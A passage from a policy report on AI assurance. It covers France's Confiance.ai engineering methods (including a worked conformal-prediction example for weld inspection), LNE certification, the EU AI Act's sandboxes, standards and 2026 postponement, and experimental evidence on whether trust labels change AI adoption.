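The 30 cases are also not a representative sample of AI in use, because an organisation that suspects its chatbot is unsafe has little reason to volunteer, and applicants have to offer IMDA something new to learn from. Vendors can advertise their participation whatever their scores were, and a careless buyer could easily mistake a published case study for a pass. *Savos featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance case studies* (2026) is one such advertisement, from the recruitment software company impress.ai.

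More organisations will expose a weak product to testers if the results stay private, but confidentiality also prevents buyers from comparing products as they can with NIST's published face recognition scores. Singapore could keep company names secret and still publish how many applications failed a serious test and how many passed after repairs. However, because it is trying to attract AI business, it has less reason than buyers do to want those numbers. IMDA also could not easily publish them at present, because it chose not to see the pilot's results and sandbox participants don't have to share theirs.

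## France's Confiance.ai: shared engineering research with industrial firms

France's Confiance.ai programme dealt with the design of AI for products whose failure could injure people or stop a factory. This is an earlier stage than Singapore's testing, which covers applications that companies have already built. Between 2021 and 2024, nine large companies, four research organisations and a few dozen smaller partners developed shared engineering methods on a budget of €45 million. They then published the methods and much of the software.

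### Why tests alone cannot show that an aircraft is safe

Makers of aircraft, trains, cars and power systems have to show that a product is safe before it enters service. When the acceptable failure rate is very low, they can't do this by testing alone. Aviation authorities generally expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about three billion test hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying.

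Engineers rely heavily on evidence about the design. They write down what the software must do, trace each part of the program to a requirement and check it. They cannot trace machine-learning software this way because it derives its rules from examples. A neural network that recognises runways may contain millions of numbers, and no engineer can say which requirement any one of them meets.

In *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle*, Chiaroni (2021) called this a major obstacle to AI in industrial products. Chiaroni, who directed the state initiative that launched Confiance.ai, hoped that better evidence from the design stage would reduce the number of tests needed for certification. He also argued that engineers have to assess the whole system, including its data, hardware and conditions of use.

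A separate French scheme, AI Challenges, offers some evidence that the obstacle was real. France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes, reported in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) that sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously assessed its robustness. Other reasons may have contributed, but a company is unlikely to install software if it can't tell when the software will fail.

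### Who paid, who led and who could use the results

Confiance.ai had a budget of €45 million for 2021 to 2024, according to the trade publication ActuIA, nearly four times the value of the contract for Britain's Centre for AI Measurement. The European Trustworthy AI Association, the programme's successor, says the state and large companies contributed. It is unclear how much each paid. The Cour des comptes found gaps in the tracking of money and results.

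The nine companies were Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The research organisations were CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, which led the programme. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024) reports 25 industrial partners in all, 15 of them start-ups, and 17 academic partners.

Companies contributed real problems, called use cases, and the partners tried tools on them. The first six use cases included inspecting welds, interpreting aerial photographs and preventing drone collisions. Sharing was fairly easy because Airbus doesn't compete with Renault, and a company can explain how it tests a weld-inspection system without giving away the system. Sharing also spread the cost of developing the methods.

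In March 2024 the founding members opened the methods and open-source tools to outsiders, including companies that had paid nothing, as IRT SystemX announced in *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024).

### The method applied to a car weld

In Renault's use case, a camera on the production line photographs a weld and software labels it normal or defective. According to *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the goal is to have operators inspect fewer welds.

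Engineers first define the operational design domain, the only conditions in which the software may operate. For the weld-inspection software, these might be four types of joint, three levels of lighting and two cameras.

The engineers then check whether the data cover those conditions. With 24 combinations of joint, lighting and camera, 12,000 photographs would average 500 for each, but there might still be none of one joint in poor light. In that case, the engineers can take more photographs or exclude that combination from the domain.

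The next step is to test robustness. CEA-List built a tool called AIMOS that alters a photograph, for example by blurring or darkening it, and checks that the change doesn't produce a wrong result. This takes little work because nobody has to label the altered photographs. But heavy blur can hide a crack, and the software's confidence should then fall, so engineers also have to decide how much blur is acceptable.

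The software also has to recognise when it is unsure. One of the tools listed by Mangeant (2025), in *Stratégies d’industrialisation de l’IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques*, is Puncc, which uses a technique called conformal prediction. Engineers take 999 welds that the model did not see in training and whose true condition they know. They give each weld a score, which is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong. They sort the scores from low to high and pick the one in position k:

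k = (n + 1) × (1 − α) = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

Here n is the number of welds and α is the accepted error rate, 1 per cent. Suppose the 990th score is 0.97. For each new weld, the software then keeps every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 3 per cent. If the new welds resemble the 999 scored welds, the true answer will be among those kept at least 99 per cent of the time. When the model puts the chance of a defect at 1 per cent, the software keeps only the answer "normal" and the weld passes. At 10 per cent it keeps both answers, and an operator inspects the weld.

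This guarantee is an average over all welds. If one weld in 200 is defective, the software could pass every defective weld and still be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Manufacturers care most about the defective welds, so engineers should calibrate the software on those separately. For a 99 per cent guarantee they need at least 99 known defects, which may take a long time to collect on a good production line.

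The guarantee also fails if conditions change, for example when the lens gets dirty. Engineers therefore monitor the software in use and send an operator the photographs that look unfamiliar.

Finally, they put the evidence into an assurance case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues (2022) combine this with risk management. The main claim might be that the software misses no more defects than operators do. Supporting claims would cover the data, the robustness tests and the monitoring, each backed by a report that an assessor can challenge. To support the main claim, the factory also needs to know how many defects operators miss, which it may never have measured.

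### Results at Renault and Air Liquide

Renault had already shown that automatic inspection was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it, especially on critical welds. In the first end-to-end trial of the method, the partners evaluated the inspection software's robustness, explainability and monitoring. IRT SystemX did not report how many defects the software missed, how many inspections it saved or whether the managers changed their minds. In 2025 the institute ran a public contest on the same problem, supported by Renault and offering €8,000 in prizes, according to IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025).

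Air Liquide uses cameras to count gas bottles, but rain, snow and darkness caused errors. Engineers left the counting model unchanged and used generative AI to remove droplets and snowflakes from the pictures and make night scenes look like day. The system then made fewer errors at night and reached a precision above 98 per cent. If precision has its usual technical meaning, a count of 5,000 bottles could still include up to 100 that were not there.

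IRT SystemX gave no error rate from before the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. An image generator could add or erase a bottle, so it needs testing too. The result was useful for stock control, but a wrong count is much less serious than a bad weld in a car.

### Papers, prototypes and certified products

Mangeant, the programme's former president, has summarised what it produced.

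| Output | Number |
|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 85 |
| Guides and methods | More than 130 |
| Software components | More than 50 |
| Industrial use cases | 13 |
| Topics contributed to standards | 9 |

The number of software components in Confiance.ai depends on what qualifies as one. CEA-List reported more than 60, including 30 developed by the programme, while the Cour des comptes reported more than 100 at varying levels of maturity. Some are therefore existing tools that the partners evaluated or adapted, and others are closer to prototypes than to finished software.

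Neither Mangeant's summary nor the March 2024 announcement names a certified product that used the method. The Renault and Air Liquide cases were trials in the companies' own engineering systems. In the aerial photography case, Thales checked its algorithm, improved the training data with synthetic images and measured performance. IRT SystemX described these as first steps needed before industrial use.

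It may be too early for certified products, since a new aircraft can take a decade to develop and authorities are still working out how to certify machine learning. Thales and Airbus jointly chair a group on aviation standards for AI. Thales (2026) also wants a standard way to qualify the AI tools that engineers use to write requirements, tests and code. Chiaroni raised a similar problem five years earlier, when he asked how anyone would validate the simulators used to test AI.

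### What continued after the funding

The programme ended in September 2024. Its members set up the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit launched in 2025 to maintain the open-source methods and tools. IRT SystemX (2025) says it also contributes to French, European and international standards committees.

A new four-year research project covers generative AI and hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with other methods. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* lists six industrial partners, including Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales. The other five founding companies are not on the list but may still use the earlier results.

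The Cour des comptes found that Confiance.ai and a parallel initiative on medical diagnosis both lost momentum when the state's coordinators left. The companies could continue their own projects, but officials had more difficulty finding out what the public money had achieved.

### LNE's certificate for AI development

LNE, France's national measurement institute, offers companies a voluntary certificate for the way they develop AI. A working group of developers, evaluators and users began writing the requirements in 2020, and LNE then invited public comments. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* covers design, development, evaluation and maintenance after release. LNE audits certificate holders every year and renews their certificates every three years.

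The certificate doesn't set requirements for a particular AI function. A certified company has shown that it chooses suitable tests and keeps checking its models, but a buyer still has to ask, for example, how often an AI weld-inspection system misses a crack. LNE also tests products, and reports that by February 2025 it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language software, image processing and robots (LNE, 2025). It also offers its certificate through an EU-funded test facility for food and farming.

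Britain chose not to start with process certificates, partly because few settled standards existed. LNE wrote its own, so companies could obtain a certificate years earlier, though buyers abroad may not recognise it. The road builder Colas said certification had reassured potential customers, and the consultancy Axionable said it had brought competitive advantages. LNE publishes these statements to attract clients, so they are weak evidence of extra sales.

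LNE also certifies organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage AI, and offers companies support in the process, according to its *ISO 42001 certification*. If that support included advice on a system LNE later audited, LNE would be checking its own work.

### INESIA, an institute without a new organisation

In January 2025 the government opened INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. It coordinates four existing bodies: LNE, Inria, the cyber security agency ANSSI and PEReN, a group of government specialists in digital regulation. INESIA's tasks are to evaluate the reliability of AI models, study the security of advanced ones and support regulators.

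The government set up INESIA without creating a new legal body, which saves the cost of building another laboratory, and INESIA can draw on LNE's long experience of measurement. But by 30 June 2025 the government had committed none of the €36 million planned for evaluation and security, and had not chosen an organisation to manage the money. The defence and security secretariat and the directorate for enterprise lead INESIA together, so France, like the United States, has given a ministry's business department a role in examining AI.

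### From weld inspectors to general-purpose models

Confiance.ai did not address generative AI, although its final white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), maintains that some results still apply. The first step of the method is the hardest to transfer, because engineers can list the conditions on a production line but not everything people might ask a chatbot. Without a list of possible requests, they can't check whether the data cover the intended use.

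Other parts transfer better. Testers can reword a question and see whether the answer changes, much as AIMOS alters a photograph, and an assurance case can cover any kind of system. Conformal prediction is harder to apply directly, because a question may have countless acceptable answers, while a weld has two possible labels.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by restricting what the model can do. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) recommended that engineers "box it in and prove it". For example, a language model could read maintenance reports and choose one of 12 fault codes, while a person handles doubtful cases. Engineers could then test it much as they test the weld inspector. Another interviewee, from telecommunications, wanted separate AI systems to write the code and its safeguards, for the same reason that programmers should not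 be the only people who test their own work.

An agent that can order parts or change a machine's settings is harder to restrict, because each action may create a new situation. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that aviation and car engineering matured once they had graded levels of assurance, which require stricter evidence where failures would be more serious. Such levels are only beginning to emerge for agents. The French method therefore suits a general-purpose model used inside a narrow product much better than it suits the model on its own.

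### Whether large firms gained more

Large firms probably gained the most. They supplied the use cases, so the partners solved problems that mattered to these firms. Their staff also held senior posts in the programme. Mangeant works for Air Liquide, and Juliette Mattioli of Thales chaired the steering committee. Renault also gained as a customer. Its industry expert Antoine Leblanc complained in IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* that many AI products on sale did not last or reflect how factories work. The shared tools let Renault check its suppliers' data and algorithms itself.

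Start-ups outnumbered large groups in the programme, and working on an Airbus or Renault problem could help a start-up win customers. But IRT SystemX's March 2024 announcement describes results only for three large companies, and there are no figures on how many start-ups won contracts. The published tools are free, but a firm with ten employees will struggle to work through more than 130 guides without the kind of team Thales can assign.

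Certification has been open to small firms in practice. According to ActuIA, LNE gave its first AI certificate to Axionable, then a young start-up. A small supplier with such a certificate may not need to prove its competence to a carmaker from scratch, although it still has to pay for the audits.

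## The EU's regulatory sandboxes and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require the makers of some AI systems to show that their products are trustworthy before selling them, whereas French manufacturers could choose whether to use the Confiance.ai methods. The Act also requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under an authority's supervision, and it relies on technical standards to spell out its broad duties. The sandboxes and the standards are both late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties they were supposed to help companies meet.

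### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that must pass an independent check under EU safety law, or a safety component of such a product. Software that reads chest X-rays usually qualifies this way, as a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

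A company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is a "provider" under the Act. The table shows what the provider of a recruitment tool would need.

| Duty | What the provider might have to show |
|---|---|
| Risk management | It has worked out how the tool could harm applicants and has reduced those risks |
| Data quality | The training data suit the task, and it has looked for bias in them |
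| Documentation and logs | An authority can check how the tool was built and trace what it did |
| Information for users | The instructions state how accurate the tool is and where it fails |
| Human oversight | A recruiter can understand, overrule and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cyber security | It performs well enough for its purpose and withstands errors and attacks |
| Quality management | Written procedures cover design, testing and monitoring after sale |

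These duties cover most of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but companies can ignore NIST's framework without penalty. A provider that breaks the EU's high-risk rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small firms, whichever is lower). The Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, according to the text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

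The provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own product and signs a declaration that it complies. X-ray software generally needs an outside assessor, because medical device law already requires one.

The Act also eases the conflict between testing for ethnic bias and protecting privacy. It allows providers of high-risk systems to use data on ethnicity, which European privacy law normally restricts, if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI.

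### A start-up's route through a sandbox

A start-up that has written a tool to rank job applicants, but doesn't know whether its bias tests would satisfy the law, can apply to the sandbox run by its national authority. The authority has three months to answer. Small firms have priority and get in free, although the authority may recover exceptional costs. Draft European Commission rules would let authorities charge larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

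The start-up and the authority then agree a written plan. It must describe the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods, according to the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58*. In this case, the plan might let two employers run the tool for three months alongside their usual recruiters. The recruiters would not see the tool's rankings until they had made their own choices, so no applicant could lose a job because of an untested product. Since the tool handles personal data, the data protection authority must also take part.

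During the trial, officials look for risks and explain how they interpret the Act's duties. They can suspend the testing if they find a serious danger that the company cannot reduce.

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and what both sides learned. The company can use the report as evidence to demonstrate compliance. Other authorities and outside assessors must take it "positively into account", but it isn't a certificate and they can still ask for more evidence.

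If the start-up keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't face administrative fines for breaking the Act. It remains liable for damage to other people, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) explains, so an applicant who missed out on a job because of the tool could still sue for compensation under the applicable law. This division is sensible because an authority that gives up its own right to punish a company shouldn't also give up the applicant's right to compensation.

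The AI Act's sandboxes give participants more protection from penalties than Singapore's AI assurance sandbox, which offers none. But they don't suspend the Act's requirements, whereas some other sandboxes do suspend legal requirements. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed common principles for sandboxes in all fields that allow temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) argues that the non-binding proposal behind this agreement could simplify regulation from the bottom up.

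### Spain's pilot and the missing sandboxes

Each EU member state originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a sandbox working, alone or jointly with others, but the deadline is now 2 August 2027. When negotiators agreed to the extension in May 2026, only one of the 27 had an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count that also found one operational sandbox, in Spain. Five countries were setting theirs up, four intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. The number of operational sandboxes had apparently not risen in nine months. That number depends partly on what qualifies, since the Future of Life Institute also described Denmark's sandbox as operational in 2025.

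Many governments had not yet passed the necessary laws. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found in June that, of 21 countries surveyed, only Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia had a national AI law in force. Finland still needed a separate law for its sandbox.

Spain had no such law either, but it started a pilot early. In April 2025 it provisionally selected 12 high-risk systems, and work began that month. The systems came from 12 Spanish companies in fields such as biometrics, employment, machinery and medical devices, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026).

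The companies received training and advice on their duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the Act. The pilot closed on 12 June 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, reports that the pilot attracted 44 applications and that 11 systems completed it.

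The pilot's main product for people outside it is a set of 16 non-binding guides, which Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published before the pilot ended. Two are introductions, 13 cover technical subjects, and one explains how to use the accompanying checklists. AESIA intends the guides as practical help until common European rules are ready, and planned to update them once the EU had amended the AI Act.

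The pilot drew almost four applications for each place, and nearly all the companies stayed to the end. But the ministry did not say in its closing statement what faults the companies found, what compliance cost them or whether any reached the market sooner. The pilot also couldn't test the protection from fines, because the high-risk duties were not yet in force and companies could not be fined for breaching them.

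Spain's sandbox, the most advanced in the EU, has had no participating companies since its pilot ended. Spain plans new calls for applicants under an AI bill that its government approved in May 2026.

Sandboxes may differ in quality as more countries open them. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more staff and money than others, and that providers might choose the least strict one. A start-up in a country with a weak authority could also get poor advice. The Commission published draft common rules in December 2025 but had not adopted them when Marcelin wrote in April. The 2026 amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox, mainly for AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group.

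### How a standard makes a duty testable

A harmonised standard can settle for every company the compliance questions that a sandbox settles for one company and one product. It is a European technical standard that carries a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows the standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. A provider may use another method, but must then prove that the method is good enough.

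The benefit is easiest to see where the law is vague. The Act requires the provider of a recruitment tool to examine its data for bias, but doesn't say how many applicants a test should include. Suppose that a tool shortlists 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. If the provider tests it on a random sample of 400 men and 400 women, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is:

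1.96 × √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ 400) ≈ 0.061

The margin of error is 6.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 6-point gap, so the provider could truthfully report that it had found no statistically significant difference between men and women. With 1,600 men and 1,600 women, the margin falls to 3.1 points and the same gap is statistically significant. A provider can therefore get a cleaner report by testing too few people, which a standard could prevent by setting a minimum sample size.

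A standard could also set the largest acceptable gap, giving providers a real pass mark. But that decision depends on values as well as engineering, and standards committees consist largely of technical experts, many of whom work for companies. A presentation by the Council of the EU mentions a special task group that helps other interested parties take part. The European Commission also reviews each standard against the Act before deciding whether to submit it for citation, according to its *General FAQ*.

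Companies that apply standards can also avoid an outside assessment. A provider of biometric software, for example, may assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission.

### Why the standards ran late

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two linked European standards bodies, to produce the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. Their joint committee on AI does the drafting. The Parliament and national governments were still negotiating the Act when the Commission made the request. The final text came out in July 2024, which left the committee nine months to fit its drafts to it.

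The subject was also unusually difficult because the AI committee had few established methods to draw on, whereas a committee in a mature field such as electrical safety can largely write down what good engineers already do. NIST and Britain's NPL are still trying to develop some of the missing methods.

The committee missed the April 2025 deadline, and the Commission then set a new one. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, while the Council's presentation gives it as August 2026. The committee missed both dates for nearly all the standards.

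A draft European standard usually goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote by national members. To save time, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that the AI standards would skip the vote if the enquiry was favourable. NIST's zero drafts are meant to save time at the start of the process.

Because of the shortcut, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publishing the first. Companies may therefore build their procedures around a text with known faults and have to change those procedures soon afterwards. That is probably still better than having no text, provided the first version is not badly wrong.

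By October 2026 the committee had finished one of the standards the Commission had requested, EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its entry into force to 14 October. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development, but the 18 include reports on subjects such as environmentally sustainable AI, and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

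CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that the new standard "changes everything". EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, including documentation and control over a system's life cycle, so it is more like the process certificate from France's LNE than a test. The provider of the recruitment tool could follow it faithfully and still not know how many applicants to test. The standards on risk management, cyber security and logging were still unfinished. CEN-CENELEC also did not say that the Commission had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, and without that citation the standard gives no presumption of conformity.

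Developers of general-purpose models have even less guidance, because as of October the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It refers developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### The postponement and the arguments over it

The 2026 amendments changed three dates.

| Requirement | Original date | New date |
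|---|---|---|
| At least one working sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for sensitive uses were due to begin. Companies had known since May that a delay was likely, but could not be certain until July.

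In the preamble, the EU says that the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities together made compliance a heavier burden than expected and would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date. This argument has considerable merit. Without a standard, each provider has to pay lawyers and engineers to interpret the law, and may have to repeat the work when the standard comes out. A large company can absorb that cost much more easily than a start-up. In many countries, providers would also have had no fully functioning authority to answer their questions.

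The EU also says the amendments do not reduce the level of protection. That may be true once the duties apply, but for 16 months job applicants will lack safeguards they would have had under the original law.

For some products, the effect of the delay will last much longer. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. If a provider sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old timetable, that tool would have had to comply from its first sale. Frequent updates will end many of these exemptions, but providers now have a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

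The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, because they have paid for compliance while their competitors have not. Companies may start preparing later next time, since the deadline could move again. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues more generally that the Act's constant experimentation and regulatory learning make it a less stable framework.

On balance, the EU was right not to enforce all the duties in August 2026, but it could have postponed fewer of them. A provider doesn't need a European standard to keep logs, write honest instructions or let a recruiter overrule the software. Starting with those duties would have protected people sooner at a modest cost, though splitting the rules would have complicated the timetable.

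The amendments also permanently reduce some of the work. All small and medium-sized firms can now use the simplified quality management that the Act had reserved for the very smallest, and simplified technical documentation is open to somewhat larger companies too. But the same law also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

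### Places to test a product

An authority can explain what the law requires, but it seldom owns a hospital ward or a factory in which to try a product. The EU therefore also funds four testing and experimentation facilities, each of which is a network of sites for one sector:

- agrifoodTEF, for food and farming
- TEF-Health, for healthcare
- AI-MATTERS, for manufacturing
- Citcom.AI, for cities and communities

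The Commission and member states planned to spend more than €220 million on the facilities over five years, according to the Future of Life Institute. That averages about €11 million a year for each facility, almost as much as the £10.5 million that Britain's Centre for AI Measurement has for four years.

The facilities offer equipment, expertise and real or realistic test conditions. A company with software that detects strokes on brain scans could use a healthcare site to test how well the software works with different scanners. The sandbox authority could then say whether the results are the kind of evidence the Act requires. Under the law, authorities must direct sandbox participants, especially small firms, to these facilities and to the more than 150 European Digital Innovation Hubs, which give advice and training.

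Cooperation across borders may be harder. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* raises the questions of how to test one product in several countries and how to share lessons between national sites. If a German authority doubts a test done in Italy, the company may have to repeat it.

Funding is also a poor guide to take-up. The Future of Life Institute's overview gives the facilities' budget but not how many companies have used them or how many faults they have found. Those figures would matter more, because a well-equipped site that few start-ups use does little to improve safety or increase sales.

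### Legal certainty or an extra procedure

How much a company gains from a sandbox depends on how unusual its product is. If nobody knows how the Act applies to a new kind of system, early advice from the authority could prevent an expensive mistake. A start-up without lawyers also gets help it would otherwise have to buy. The provider of an ordinary recruitment tool gains less, because it can assess its own product without involving an authority. If it enters a sandbox, it agrees to a plan, supervision and a report, and shows its weaknesses to officials who may later inspect it. In return, it gets advice and a document that other authorities must consider but need not follow.

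The timetable makes sandboxes less useful at first. A country can open its sandbox as late as 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules for sensitive uses begin to apply. An applicant might wait three months for a decision, and Spain's pilot took 14 months. A company on that schedule would have to comply with the rules, or stay off the market, long before it received an exit report.

Capacity is limited too. If each of the 27 EU countries admitted 12 systems a year, as Spain did once, sandboxes would handle 324 a year, probably only a small share of the AI systems used in hiring, lending, schools and medical devices. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning, based on financial sandboxes, that paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh the benefits.

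Any legal certainty most firms get will therefore come from standards and published guidance. The best use of a sandbox may be to find where the rules are unclear and publish the answers, as Spain tried to do with its guides. Authorities have to report on their sandboxes every year, and these reports would help more companies if they included participants' questions and officials' answers.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued in autumn 2026 that pro-innovation regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The high-risk rules cannot yet provide evidence for or against this claim, because no provider has had to comply with them and no buyer has been able to choose a product because it complies.

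## Evidence on whether safeguards help or slow adoption and innovation

Governments justify these programmes by claiming that people and companies adopt AI more readily when it is trustworthy, and that safeguards need not slow innovation. The programmes have published little that could test either claim. The best evidence on adoption comes from surveys and experiments with invented or simulated products. Research on innovation has mostly examined older rules in finance, mobile apps and medical devices, fields that only partly resemble AI.

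### What people and firms say holds them back

Surveys show that many people distrust AI and use it anyway. In 2025 Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 per cent used AI regularly, so at least one person in five used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Some of them may use it only for tasks where a mistake does little harm, so distrust could still limit what people do with AI.

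Companies tend to give reasons other than distrust for not adopting AI. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked firms in 2023 what made AI hard to adopt, 39 per cent cited difficulty finding a use for it, 21 per cent cost and 16 per cent a lack of skills. These answers seem to conflict with the British AI minister's description of trust as one of the biggest barriers to adoption. However, some firms that had difficulty finding a use for AI may have meant that they couldn't find one they would trust it with, and a survey can't separate these firms from the rest.

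### Labels and stated intentions

A certification label makes people say they are more willing to use an AI system. In three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined using fictional AI products, such as MyJob, which decides whether a job applicant gets an interview. Some participants saw a label certifying the product as trustworthy, with an explanation of what the label meant.

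In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised the intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a plain label raised it by 2.2 points and a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. In the third, with 846 people recruited to be representative of the British population, the label added only about half a point for a music recommendation service and slightly more for MyJob, though the difference between the two services could be due to chance. The first two samples were mostly young people recruited through social media, so the smaller effect in the third experiment is probably the better guide.

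De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less. Certification could therefore move customers from one vendor to another without increasing total adoption, and a good vendor that can't afford the audit would lose sales.

These findings don't show that labels lead people to better products. MyJob is fictional, so participants could not check whether it deserved its label, and a label from a careless auditor might have increased trust just as much. The longer label increased trust even though extra words on a label don't make an audit more thorough. Job applicants also seldom get to choose the software an employer uses.

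Other researchers have found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that trust seals generally made no difference, but that people trusted the AI system more if they trusted the institution behind the seal. If that is right, a well-known public body has an advantage over a new private certifier. It also has more to lose from a bad certificate, which supports NIST's decision to restrict what members of its AI consortium may say about their membership.

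A label's effect may not last once people have used the product. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, describes an experiment with 644 people on an AI system for spotting bacterial infestations. Before using the system, participants gave the certified version an average trust score of 3.53 and the uncertified version 3.19. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed them more. A certifier that passes weak products may therefore damage confidence in its own label, at least where users can see the mistakes, which a rejected job applicant, for example, usually can't.

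### Choices with money at stake

People's choices are better evidence than their intentions. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions each and paid them about ten pence for each correct answer. Participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent.

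Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label that was only partly reliable, because every good system had a high score but so did a third of the bad ones. The researchers also varied the number of bad systems. The table shows how informative a high score was and how many more correct answers people gave with the labels.

| Bad systems among the ten | Chance that a system with a high score was good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
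|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The labels clearly improved decisions in two of the three markets, because people who used AI picked fewer bad systems. They didn't make people use AI more often, so a government that measured only adoption would have judged them a failure.

When nine of the ten systems were bad, the labels hardly helped, because most systems with a high score were bad too. Erlei and colleagues gave a separate group of 30 people full information in this market, so they could always identify the one good system. They still handed over only 58 per cent of their decisions, and earned about 20 per cent less than they would have by always using it. Some people may have overrated their own judgement or preferred to decide for themselves, which better testing alone would not change.

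The experiment models a consumer choosing an app fairly well, but not a hospital buying software, because hospitals run trials, negotiate prices and ask other hospitals. The bad systems were also unrealistically bad, since a coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. This made avoiding them worth more than avoiding an ordinary weak product would be.

Older markets offer evidence from real purchases. In their review of earlier research, Erlei and colleagues note that prominently displayed hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards in healthcare also influenced patients, but some providers responded by selecting patients who would improve their figures. An AI vendor could similarly avoid customers with messy data. Grading would probably work less well for AI than for restaurants, because a kitchen does much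 the same job for every customer and an inspector can see whether it is clean.

### What Britain's financial sandbox did for start-ups

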